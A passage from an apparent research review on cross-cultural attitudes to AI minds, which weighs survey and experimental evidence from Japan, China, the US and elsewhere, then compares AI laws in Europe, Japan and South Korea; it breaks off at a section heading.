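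Surveys of single countries are difficult to compare because the results depend so much on how the question is worded. In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, 1,736 people in Poland rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74 per cent credited it with at least minimal consciousness. In an American study described in the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, two-thirds of people thought it had some degree of consciousness. But Comșa cites another American survey, which asked a different question, and only about 20 per cent judged that sentient AI already existed. The two American results differ by nearly 50 percentage points, while the Polish result is within about 7 points of the American survey that asked a similar question. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries,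 one in three believed that their AI might be conscious.

The largest study to ask the same questions in many countries is about what AI could become. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024) asked 10,000 people to rate from 0 to 100 how far AI "at its full potential" could have eight traits, including warmth, sincerity and imagination. To estimate how much countries would differ by chance, the researchers built 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole sample. Depending on the trait, the average ratings had a standard deviation of 6 to 11 points across the real countries and 1 to 2 points across the artificial ones.

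Countries therefore differ by far more than chance would produce, but nationality explains only a small part of why individuals disagree. Answers on a 100-point scale often have a standard deviation of around 30 points, and if that holds here, nationality accounts for roughly 4 to 13 per cent of the variation. The comparison with artificial countries also can't show whether people in different countries hold different beliefs or just use the scale differently.

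### Habits in using rating scales

People in some countries tend to choose high numbers on survey scales, while people in others avoid the ends. East Asians have a reputation for choosing the middle. Dong and colleagues note that researchers who worry about this can convert scores to ranks, which show what people in each country consider AI most and least capable of. But ranks don't show how much mind people see in AI overall, which is what the cultural explanation is about.

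A preference for answers near the middle of the scale probably does not explain the low ratings in Japan and South Korea. Suppose people there found the chatbot as humanlike as Indonesians or Brazilians did, at about 3.98, but reported 3.29 because they pulled every answer towards the midpoint of 3. This would have moved their average 70 per cent closer to the midpoint and reduced the spread of their answers by the same proportion. But the lower-scoring group had a slightly wider spread than the higher-scoring one (1.25 against 1.19). That group also includes Germans and Americans, so the Japanese and Korean answers could still have a narrow spread, but only if the German and American answers varied unusually widely.

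A habit of giving everything high marks is harder to rule out. It would raise a country's average without changing the spread, and could in principle produce the entire gap between the groups. Participants chose between "machine-like" and "humanlike", so they couldn't have been agreeing with a statement out of politeness. But people who enjoyed the conversation might still have rated the chatbot generously on every quality.

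One remedy is to have people rate other things as well. *The Awareness Attribution Scale* (Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 Italians how far 14 statements, such as "can think about an idea", applied to a rock, a humanoid robot, a dog and a human. The averages on a five-point scale were 1.16, 2.68, 3.77 and 4.90. This put the robot about 41 per cent of the way from the rock to the human, and the dog about 70 per cent. If people in another country rated everything higher, the robot's position relative to the rock and the human would stay about the same.

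Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked about only one chatbot, so their results can't be corrected this way. A fuller study might look like *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), in which 1,108 Americans rated selections from 14 kinds of AI and 12 other things, some of them inanimate. Repeating it in Japan, Nigeria and Brazil would show whether people there see more mind in AI in particular or just give higher ratings in general.

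### Words that do not match

Researchers usually check a translated survey by having someone who has not seen the original translate it back. This caught a mistake in the Italian awareness scale. The statement that a robot "can understand why it has its own identity" came back as "can understand because it has its own identity", since *perché* means both "why" and "because". Sarda Gou and colleagues reworded the statement.

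Back-translation is worse at catching words whose meanings only partly overlap. The Japanese word *kokoro* can mean heart, mind, feeling or spirit. A translator could turn "mind" into *kokoro* and back, yet a Japanese respondent who says that a robot has no *kokoro* may mean that it is insincere, not that it can't think. Spatola and colleagues make the same point about their own questions. Where people think of minds as human, asking whether a robot has a mind is close to asking how human it is, while elsewhere it is closer to asking whether the robot can think and feel. They doubt that researchers can compare the answers directly.

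Speakers of the same language can also disagree about what a word means. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) therefore begins by asking people what consciousness, sentience or agency requires, with options such as awareness of the world, the capacity for pleasure and pain, and acting on desires. If Brazilians took "conscious" to mean alert and responsive while Germans took it to mean capable of suffering, they could hold the same views about a chatbot but rate it very differently. Questions about specific capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, avoid much of this ambiguity.

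*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that survey researchers tend to treat what people say about AI as what they think. Someone can call a chatbot conscious, or say that it cares, without believing it. If such talk is more normal in some countries than in others, researchers could mistake a difference in how people talk for a difference in what they believe.

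### Who answers, and about which machine

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who take surveys online. In the United States or Japan, they are a fairly broad part of the public. In Nigeria or Egypt, they are likely to be more urban and better educated than the average citizen, even when the sample matches the population by age and sex. Language narrows the samples further. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran their survey in English in Nigeria and in Hindi in India, where hundreds of millions of people don't speak Hindi at home. They also excluded 481 people, mostly for failing an attention check, which left 1,100. Such exclusions can distort a comparison if they remove a larger share of people in some countries than in others.

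Spatola and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a British website, and had found only 54 Japanese participants after a week. Japanese people who sign up for a foreign survey site may well be less traditional than other Japanese people, which could help explain why the East Asian sample was only slightly more animist than the Western one.

Studies with better samples tend to measure something other than how much mind people see in AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries but measures concern and excitement about AI. Other studies measure liking. In one, East Asians expected to enjoy talking to chatbots more than Westerners did, as Setionago reported in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (2025).

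The type of machine may matter as much as the sample. Supporters of the animism account mostly write about robots, pets, tools and houses, which have bodies and a place in people's lives. The ten-country experiment used a text chatbot, which has neither, and the researchers accept that a voice or a body might produce stronger reactions. Japan could therefore be unusual in how it sees robots and ordinary in how it sees chatbots. In that case the animism account could still hold for robots, but it would not cover many of the systems that worry AI safety researchers, which are software without a body.

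### What holds up

Comparisons within a country are the least affected by these problems, because the people being compared share a language and use rating scales in much the same way. The effect of humanlike design in Brazil, Germany and the United States is therefore secure, and so, less certainly, is the link between animist beliefs and seeing mind in robots. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* also makes comparisons within countries, using data from 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six, the moral standing people gave to an entity was most closely related to how much they thought it could feel. This makes it more likely that experience, as a part of mind perception, means something similar in different places.

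Differences between countries are less certain. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil give chatbots higher ratings for humanlikeness, but an unknown share of the gap could come from a general tendency to give high ratings and from unrepresentative survey panels. For the same reasons, it would be risky to conclude that Japanese people see less mind in AI than Brazilians do. There is no sign in the data that people in Japan and South Korea see more mind in chatbots than Americans and Germans do. Showing that they do would require asking about particular capacities and having the same people also rate a dog, a rock and a human being.

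## Whether seeing a mind makes AI seem more dangerous

Even if people in East Asia do see more mind in machines, the cultural explanation also requires that seeing a mind in a machine makes the machine seem less dangerous, at least to them.

### Rival or companion

There are two opposed ideas about the effect of seeing a mind in a machine. The first is that the machine becomes a possible rival. If it can set goals and make plans, it may want something its owners do not, and it may be able to get it. Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, such as the loss of jobs, resources or lives, from symbolic threats to people's values or their sense of being unique. A machine with a mind could pose both, and the argument about human exceptionalism is mostly about symbolic threats.

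According to the other idea, a machine that can feel and understand could be a companion. It may care about people, or at least be good company, while a machine with no inner life may seem colder and more alarming.

The same person could see AI as both a companion and a rival. A widower may be glad that his care robot seems to understand him and still worry about what it would do if its instructions changed. Seeing AI as a rival also emphasises its agency, whereas seeing it as a companion emphasises its capacity for experience.

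### An assistant that chooses its own goals

Pauketat and colleagues tested autonomy and sentience separately. Their American participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on, and when a cool breeze came in, it decided to stop calculating and read about wind. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time afterwards. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be, for instance to future generations.

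Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was small. It was 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment (254 people), and the published statistics imply about 0.24 in the third (741 people) and about 0.11 in the fourth (1,451 people). At 0.11, a random person who had read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI than a random person who had not about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if autonomy had no effect.

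Sentience raised perceived harm only in the second experiment, by 0.32 standard deviations. People in that experiment read nothing about autonomy, and those who read about the sentient Corion also assumed it was much more autonomous. In the third and fourth experiments, everyone learned whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer significantly affected perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience may frighten people mainly because they assume that a machine that feels also acts for itself. They also suggest that changes in the news may explain the different results, since they ran the third experiment after the release of ChatGPT.

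In the largest experiment, sentience raised moral concern only slightly more than autonomy did.

So agency makes an AI seem more like a rival to Americans, while experience makes it seem like something closer to a companion. This fits poorly with an explanation based on animist beliefs about inner life. Adjusting for how strongly participants believed that AI systems can have souls did not change the main results of the first two experiments. But Pauketat and colleagues had no participants outside the United States, so their experiments can't show whether an autonomous Corion would alarm people in Tokyo or Beijing.

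In the experiments, people who saw more harm in AI were considerably more likely to support bans on advanced AI (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). Yet making Corion autonomous, which raised perceived harm, never significantly changed support for bans. Making Corion sentient raised support in one experiment, lowered it in another and made no difference in the third. The rise in perceived harm may have been too small to affect views on policy. Perceived harm and support for bans may also go together because both come from something else, such as a general distrust of technology companies.

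### The same face, labelled as a robot

In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) tested the companion idea by showing Americans and Japanese people pictures of robots and asking how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel interacting with the robots. They reversed these answers to get a comfort score from 0 to 10.

In the first study, 250 Americans and 143 Japanese people each saw one home robot, either Jibo or Kuri, which don't look very human, or Nadine, an android with humanlike skin and hair. American comfort fell from about 7.2 for Jibo and Kuri to 4.9 for Nadine. Japanese comfort fell from about 6.2 to 5.5, which was not statistically significant. With fewer than 50 Japanese people per robot, the study could easily have missed a modest drop. The Japanese participants also took the survey in English.

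The second study, with 200 Americans and 193 Japanese people, was in each group's own language. It added a photograph of the woman who designed Nadine in her own likeness. Some participants were told that she was a human being and others that she was a robot. The average comfort scores were:

| What participants saw | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, labelled as human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
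| Kuri, a simple robot | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The same woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine, an android | 3.34 | 5.19 |

The label alone lowered comfort by 3.74 points among Americans and 1.74 among Japanese people. The photograph was the same, so the robot's appearance cannot explain the drop. Human exceptionalism predicts the American reaction. But Japanese people reacted in the same direction, about half as strongly, and were also significantly less comfortable with Nadine than with Kuri. The paper's summary, that human likeness lowers comfort among Americans but not Japanese, fits the first study better than the second.

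The third study is the most relevant to mind perception. About 200 people in each country read about Pepper, a customer service robot. Some read that it could understand and express emotions, and others read that it could not. Describing Pepper as emotional lowered Americans' comfort with it from 6.78 to 5.86 and raised Japanese participants' comfort from 5.02 to 5.64. Castelo and Sarvary assigned the descriptions at random, so this is good evidence that the same information about a robot's mind can have opposite effects in two countries.

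The American participants were slightly more comfortable than the Japanese with the emotional Pepper, and much more comfortable with the unemotional one. In the first study, too, Americans were significantly more comfortable with the two simple robots. These results are not evidence that Japanese people are more at ease with robots. The two groups differ in how they react as a robot becomes more humanlike, not in how much they like robots in general.

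Japanese participants in the third study also saw more mind in robots. The gap was largest for having a soul, the judgement furthest from agency, which Japanese participants rated at 2.93 on a scale from 0 to 10 and Americans at 0.71. The ratings for consciousness were 3.24 and 1.38, and those for having a mind of their own were 2.97 and 2.25. All of these averages are low, so the typical Japanese participant was more open than the typical American to the idea that robots have souls, but did not firmly believe it.

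Among people who read about the emotional Pepper, those who saw more mind, soul and consciousness in robots tended to be more comfortable. The correlation was 0.25 in Japan and 0.08 in the United States. This difference fits the cultural explanation, but with about 100 people per country it could easily be due to chance. Even in Japan, beliefs about robots' minds accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in comfort.

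### Older surveys in which Japan was the worried country

Earlier surveys had cast doubt on Japan's reputation. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) found that Japanese participants were significantly more concerned than others about how robots might affect society.

In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) compared attitudes toward robots among 467 people from seven countries. They recruited about half of the participants through online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative. Japanese participants worried about robots' effect on society and about emotional interactions with them.

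Worry about emotional dealings with robots does not necessarily contradict the result for Pepper, where emotions raised Japanese comfort, because the two studies asked about different things. A person may prefer a shop robot that recognises a customer's mood and still think it unhealthy for a society to become attached to machines. Samples from Aibo fan clubs are also a poor guide to national opinion, because the kind of person who joins may differ from country to country.

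Other comparisons have mixed results. Castelo and Sarvary mention a survey in which British people felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people did, and an experiment in which Americans were more comfortable than Japanese people with robots described as curious or friendly. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues) cites a review of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan and Korea have more exposure to robots but view them less positively than people in countries such as the United States, Australia and France.

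### Whether it is wrong to shoot at a robot

A person can think a machine deserves kindness and still think it dangerous. In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues studied views about kindness to robots. They asked 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan to judge 13 ways of mistreating a robot, such as firing a pellet gun at one in the woods. Japanese participants found the mistreatment less acceptable, by 0.54 standard deviations. A random Japanese participant would therefore object more than a random American about 65 per cent of the time.

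In this large sample, Japan and the United States had almost the same average scores for treating objects as if they were alive and for anthropomorphism, so greater animism in Japan does not explain the difference. But these habits related to moral care differently in the two countries. In Japan, people with stronger animist and anthropomorphic habits objected more to harming robots (a standardised coefficient of 0.19). In the United States, they objected very slightly less (−0.06).

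Anthropocentrism was higher among Americans than among Japanese people, and it was a much stronger predictor in the United States, with a coefficient of −0.22, compared with an absolute value of 0.06 in Japan. Ikari and colleagues conclude that anthropocentrism is the main driver of the difference between the two countries. If they are right, the cultural explanation should rest less on Japanese beliefs about spirits and more on American beliefs about how humans rank relative to other beings.

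Religion itself mattered little. Believers in the United States were slightly less concerned about robots than non-believers, and believers in Japan slightly more, but neither coefficient was larger than 0.08. Once the researchers took anthropocentrism and animism into account, religious belief and attendance added nothing significant. A person's religion may still affect these values, and an additional analysis was consistent with this.

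None of this shows how dangerous people think robots are. In the experiments with Corion, the capacity to feel raised people's moral concern but did not reliably raise their fear, so the Japanese respondents could have greater moral concern for robots and fear them a lot or a little.

### Treating an AI well and expecting it to behave well

Karpus and colleagues observed what people did when money was at stake, which avoids some of the problems of asking for opinions. They had 600 people in Japan play one of two games against another person or an AI, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment.

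In the first game, player one can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or pass the decision to player two. Player two can then share, so that each gets 70, or keep 100 and leave player one with nothing. Player one has already cooperated by then, so player two faces no risk and only has to decide whether to take advantage of that cooperation.

Americans shared with a human 75 per cent of the time and with an AI 34 per cent. For Japanese participants, the rates were 66 and 56 per cent. In a second game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose without knowing the other's choice. Among Americans, 49 per cent cooperated with a human and 36 per cent with an AI. Japanese participants cooperated at almost the same rate with both, 41 per cent with a human and 42 per cent with an AI.

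Japanese players who took advantage of a cooperative AI also felt guiltier about it than American players did. On a scale from 0 to 6, the Japanese players rated their guilt at 2.5 and the Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

Karpus and colleagues say that people in Japan do not exploit AI, a stronger claim than their data support. When they combined the two games, Japanese players were 8 percentage points less likely to cooperate with an AI than with a human. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger, but it comes mainly from the first game. In the second, the difference could be due to chance.

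Player one's decision bears more directly on danger, because player one can lose everything if the AI is selfish. When the other player was an AI, about the same share of participants took the risk in Japan (79 per cent) as in the United States (78 per cent). Japanese player twos were, if anything, less confident in the AI, with 70 per cent predicting that it would cooperate, compared with 83 per cent of Americans. Japanese participants therefore treated AI better than Americans did, but not because they expected more cooperation from it.

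People may be kind to an AI for reasons unrelated to how it will behave, which is a problem for any argument that infers confidence in machines' safety from comfort with them. Karpus and colleagues suggest two possible reasons that don't require any belief about machine minds: Japanese players may have cared more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may have imagined a person who would benefit from the AI's winnings.

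In some research, participants in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than one with a human driver. Their views were closer to those of American participants than to those of Japanese participants.

### Talking to chatbots

The chatbot study that Setionago reported had 1,659 participants in two surveys. It is better evidence of how people react to software, although participants only imagined or read a conversation.

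The first survey covered students in Canada, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent. Both groups expected to enjoy talking to a friend much more than to a chatbot, but the gap was smaller among those of East Asian descent (1.60 standard deviations, compared with 2.85). Those born in Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot slightly less than those born elsewhere. This suggests that growing up in Canada makes a difference, although the students born abroad could also have had more experience with Asian chatbots.

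The second survey compared 360 Americans, 314 Chinese people and 310 Japanese people. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Participants also read about someone who felt an emotional connection after an online chat. Chinese participants approved about equally whether the other party was a chatbot or a human. American and Japanese participants approved less when it was a chatbot, to a similar degree. Japanese participants were more unnerved by the conversation than Americans were, whether it was with a chatbot or a human.

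China and Japan therefore differed from each other, and the Japanese results were mixed. Chinese participants also scored higher than both Japanese and American participants on animism and anthropomorphism. If Shinto explained these scores, Japanese participants should have scored highest.

The Japanese participants scored higher than the Americans on animism and anthropomorphism, but Ikari and colleagues found no difference in a much larger sample. The two studies used different questions about animism, and online panels vary between companies. Until someone explains the disagreement, it is unsafe to treat higher Japanese animism as established.

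### Wanting control and wanting connection

Ge and colleagues came closer to AI safety by asking how important it is for people to control what an AI does. Each of 348 people considered one of six future uses of AI, such as managing a home or protecting wildlife. On a scale from 1 to 5, European Americans rated control at 4.21 and Chinese respondents rated it at 3.72. Chinese respondents rated a sense of connection with the AI higher than European Americans did, at 3.81 compared with 2.61.

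Cultural group accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in answers about connection, but only 5 per cent for control. Chinese respondents rated control almost as highly as connection, with an average of 3.72, well above the middle of the scale. They seem to have wanted both, and to have been far from indifferent to losing control.

The contrast was sharper when respondents chose between pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI. Seventy-six per cent of Chinese respondents preferred an AI with autonomy to one with little autonomy, compared with 28 per cent of European Americans. About half of the Chinese respondents and a fifth of the European Americans wanted AI to interact with people on terms set by the AI.

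Autonomy is the trait that made AI seem more harmful to the Americans who read about Corion. Ge and colleagues' results could mean that autonomy worries Chinese people less, which would directly support the second step of the cultural explanation. But the researchers asked about an ideal AI, which presumably behaves well. To test that interpretation, they would have to describe an autonomous AI whose aims are unknown or bad.

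### Why mediation does not settle the cause

The chatbot study and Ge and colleagues' study both used mediation analysis to explain the differences they found. In the chatbot study, Chinese and Japanese participants attributed more human qualities to technology than Americans did, and people who attributed more of these qualities expected to enjoy chatbots more. This tendency to anthropomorphize statistically accounted for part of the gap in expected enjoyment with Americans.

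The calculation multiplies the strength of the first link by that of the second to get an indirect effect, and the rest of the total effect is the direct effect. Ge and colleagues used this method to examine why Chinese respondents preferred an AI with more capacity to influence people. The indirect effect was 0.17 through the importance of control and 0.39 through connection, and the direct effect was 0.71. The two mediators therefore account for about 44 per cent of the total effect of 1.27.

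These numbers would look much the same if the causes ran in a different order. Suppose that people in China enjoy chatbots more because their chatbots are better, and that enjoying a chatbot leads people to see it as having a mind. Country, anthropomorphism and enjoyment would still be correlated, and the standard calculation could still give a significant indirect effect through anthropomorphism. The chatbot study acknowledges that use and anthropomorphism may reinforce each other.

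An unmeasured confounder, such as enthusiasm for technology, could have the same effect by making people both rate machines' abilities highly and want to talk to them. In the first chatbot survey, the general measure of anthropomorphism did not mediate the difference. The researchers found mediation only with a single question on robot consciousness that they picked afterwards. The second survey is stronger because they committed to the analysis in advance. This protects against choosing a convenient result, but does not show which factor came first.

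Random assignment is the usual remedy. Pauketat and colleagues randomly varied the machine's mind and measured perceived harm, but only among Americans. Castelo and Sarvary randomly varied a robot's emotions in two countries, but measured comfort. Researchers could combine the two designs by describing an autonomous AI to half of the participants in each country and asking all of them how dangerous AI is. If autonomy raised fear in the United States but not in Japan, that would directly support the second step.

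Much of the existing evidence also predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Castelo and Sarvary published their experiments two months earlier. Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data in the summer of 2021, and their American data are older still. Bartneck's surveys date from when the best-known social robot was a toy dog. Most of those participants could only imagine a machine that could hold a conversation on any subject, but many will have since used one at work.

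### Worry and fear in national surveys

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea.

In the ten-country chatbot experiment, the United States and South Korea were both in the group that found the chatbot less humanlike, while Brazil was in the group that found it more humanlike. Yet Americans and Brazilians both worry more about AI than South Koreans do. So although the contrast between the United States and South Korea resembles the popular story about East and West, these three country averages don't support the idea that seeing a mind makes people calm.

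Low worry does not imply enthusiasm either, because Pew's respondents could also answer that they were equally concerned and excited. For the typical country surveyed, 42 per cent gave that answer, 34 per cent were mainly concerned and only 16 per cent were mainly excited.

In their 20-country study, Dong and colleagues asked more directly about fear of AI doing six jobs: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. The cultural explanation predicts low fear in Japan and China, and this is some of the best survey evidence for it. Turkey's low fear fits the explanation less well, because the country is mostly Muslim and has no reputation for animism.

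Dong and colleagues explain these fears differently, and in their explanation perceived mind does play a part. They asked people which traits a job requires, such as warmth or sincerity, and how far AI could ever have those traits. People were more afraid of AI in a job when they thought it would fall short of what the job requires. On this account, someone who believes AI could be warm has less reason to fear an AI nurse. Culture affects this fear in two ways, because countries differ in what they expect of a nurse and in what they expect of AI.

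This supports the companion idea within limits, because it concerns AI that is not good enough for a job, and a warmer or more imaginative AI would be better at most of the six jobs. Loss of control is a different kind of danger, since a system that is very good at planning would be harder to stop. Someone to whom AI seems very capable could therefore be relaxed about AI doctors but alarmed about superintelligence. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 American survey in which 48 per cent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Comparing answers to a question like that across countries would provide much better evidence about AI safety than comparing answers about nurses and judges.

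### Is Japan optimistic?

The evidence on Japan, the usual example of an animist country at ease with machines, is mixed. Japanese people report little fear of AI being used in specific jobs. They object more than Americans to mistreating robots and are less put off by humanlike ones. But they are less comfortable than Americans with simple robots, more unnerved by accounts of online conversations and no more willing to risk their money on an AI's good behaviour. In Bartneck's surveys, they also worried about how robots would affect society.

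Two explanations could reconcile these findings, and low fear in Japan does not amount to optimism under either. Japanese people may regard robots as having some moral standing without expecting great things of them, or Japanese respondents may tend to avoid strong answers either way. The games count against a simple version of the second explanation, because Karpus and colleagues found that Japanese players were as ready as Americans to report extreme emotions when both sides had cooperated.

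### Familiarity, money and trust

Beliefs about machine minds seem to explain little of the difference between countries. Familiarity may explain more, and several of these studies measured it.

The results don't support the idea that Japanese people are calm about robots because they are surrounded by them. Ikari and colleagues found no difference between Japan and the United States in exposure to robots and stories about them. In the second study by Castelo and Sarvary, Japanese participants came across robots in the media less often than Americans did. Once the researchers took other factors into account, familiarity with robots did not predict comfort with them in that study, but seeing them as lifelike did.

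In Bartneck's 2007 survey, people who had interacted with an Aibo robot dog had more positive attitudes toward robots, but owning one made no further difference. Ge and colleagues found that people more familiar with AI placed more importance on both connecting with it and controlling it. If using AI makes people want both, the spread of chatbots could make a population friendlier to AI and more demanding about its safety.

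Familiarity with technology is most plausible as an explanation for attitudes in China. Chinese participants in the chatbot study reported more exposure to advanced technology than the Americans or the Japanese, and were also the most favourable to chatbots. Anthropomorphism still mediated the difference when the researchers controlled for exposure. But they measured exposure with one question and anthropomorphism of technology with eight, and a cruder measure tends to make a cause look weaker than it is.

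Economic outlook is harder to assess. Ge and colleagues found differences between Chinese and American respondents that remained after adjusting for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. But adjusting for income doesn't account for expectations, since a modestly paid worker in a fast-growing economy may be more hopeful about how technology will affect their job prospects than a well-paid worker in a stagnant one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that fear of being replaced at work could affect what people want from AI, but they did not measure that fear.

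Comparing China and Japan gives a rough test of whether economic hopes drive attitudes to AI. The two countries share Buddhist and Confucian traditions, but China's economy has grown much faster for decades, so Chinese people should be more enthusiastic. In the chatbot study they were, but they also scored higher on animism, so the result fits both explanations. The link that Flanders and Nungsari found between optimism about science and a favourable view of AI is more useful, because people can acquire that optimism from a lifetime of rising living standards, without any belief about spirits or minds.

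People may also worry less about AI if they trust their government to regulate it competently, but trust can't be the whole explanation. In Pew's survey, 22 per cent of adults in Greece and 44 per cent in the United States trusted their own country to regulate AI, yet about half of adults in each were more concerned than excited about it. Trust may still matter within countries. To find out, researchers would have to compare people in the same country who differ in trust but are alike in their job prospects, their use of AI and how much mind they see in it.

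## Whether AI laws in Japan, South Korea, Europe and the United States follow culture

In Pew's survey, Americans were much more worried about AI than South Koreans. Yet South Korea has a binding general law on AI, and the United States has no such federal law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if governments simply turned public fear into law.

### How a belief could reach a law

The most obvious way for beliefs about machine minds to influence law is through voters, but officials and the experts they consult can also write their own beliefs into a draft. Companies can lobby too, although they are more likely to promote their interests than their views on machine minds. A country's legal tradition may also favour certain kinds of rule, whatever the technology.

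In the United States, culture seems to have little influence on AI law through voters, perhaps because people who worry about AI don't always want the government to regulate it. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which Americans doubted that government could handle AI and preferred regulation led by industry. But lawmakers sometimes act as though voters want rules. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation from a budget bill. Some senators may have been defending their states' powers more than AI regulation itself.

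Opinion and law match better in Europe. In a November 2019 survey of ten European countries that Wilczek and colleagues analysed, 58 per cent of people thought ethical AI required public policy intervention, and 18 per cent thought industry could ensure it alone. The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024. Much of the drafting depended on what a small number of people believed about AI, so the match doesn't show that public opinion caused the law.

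Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* describes how scandals shaped the European Commission's approach to AI. When the Commission began its work, officials had in mind scandals that included an Amazon recruitment tool that marked down women's CVs and a Dutch fraud-detection system that wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on benefits. The Commission therefore treated AI mainly as software that makes unfair decisions about people, and its list of high-risk uses included hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement.

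ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit these categories. Legislators needed rules for general-purpose models quickly, and they consulted researchers who feared that AI might surpass people and pursue harmful goals. These researchers believed that AI becomes more capable, and so more dangerous, as developers use more computing power to train it. The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires its developer to test it for dangers and report serious incidents.

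This is good evidence that beliefs about what AI is can change a law. But two very different beliefs influenced the same law within a few years, and each came from a community of experts. The researchers who worried about powerful AI shared many of their assumptions with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, none of which is based in the EU. Boine mentions the Golem and Frankenstein as long-standing influences on how societies imagine intelligent machines, but traces no provision of the Act to them.

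Karpiuk-Wawryszuk and Kasprowicz (2025), in *Legal Cultures and Strategies for Implementing Artificial Intelligence Regulations*, conclude that the values in American and European legal traditions, not economic strategy, determined how each side approached AI. In their account, American law puts liberty first and so relies on non-binding guidelines, while European law starts from dignity and shared rights and aims for a coherent system of norms.

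Karpiuk-Wawryszuk and Kasprowicz reached this conclusion by reading legal documents, without testing other explanations, and the documents contain plenty of economic strategy. They include a 2019 American executive order called "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" and a European white paper that favoured a common law partly to stop member states from adopting conflicting rules. They also suggest that countries whose law relies on precedent may be more flexible about AI, while those that rely on written codes may want a comprehensive framework. But Japan and South Korea both rely on written codes, and their AI laws are very different.

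### Japan and South Korea

South Korea's parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, and Japan's passed its own in May 2025. The official English version of the Japanese law is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) translates the South Korean law's aims and definitions, and Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes the duties it imposes.

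| | Japan's AI Promotion Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fully in force | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Stated aims | Better lives and a sound economy | Human rights and dignity, quality of life, national competitiveness |
| Main duties of companies | Try to make active use of AI; cooperate with government measures | Manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, explain its results and keep it under human oversight; tell users about AI and label its output |
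| Most powerful models | No special duties | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry |
| Banned uses | None | None |
| Largest fine | None | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

South Korea's category of "high-impact" AI includes systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as nuclear power, health care, hiring, lending and school assessment. The Japanese Act has no such category. It asks even ordinary citizens to try to take more interest in AI. Japan's government can issue guidelines, study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give advice. Existing laws still apply, but a company that ignored the guidelines would face no penalty under the Act.

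The laws differ less in practice than on paper. In November 2025, the South Korean government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines (Ministry of Science and ICT, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*). Six months after the law took effect, companies were still unsure what counted as high-impact AI (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Under amendments that took effect that month, public bodies had to consider AI products first when buying. In October, Amazon Web Services, which has an interest in light enforcement, cited South Korea's preference for guidance over punishment as an example for other countries (심, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, 2026).

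The Japanese and South Korean laws both promote the AI industry, and neither bans any use of AI. This could be taken to support the cultural explanation, but there is no sign that beliefs about machine minds are the reason. The Japanese Act defines AI as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and the dangers it lists are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It does not mention companionship or harmony between people and machines. South Korea's statement of aims begins with human rights and dignity, as a European law's might.

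In a summary of the Act, Japan's Cabinet Office says the country needed a new law because it was lagging behind in AI and because many citizens were concerned about AI. The second reason also fits badly with the popular story, because it suggests that officials did not think the Japanese were at ease with AI.

### Why Seoul followed Brussels

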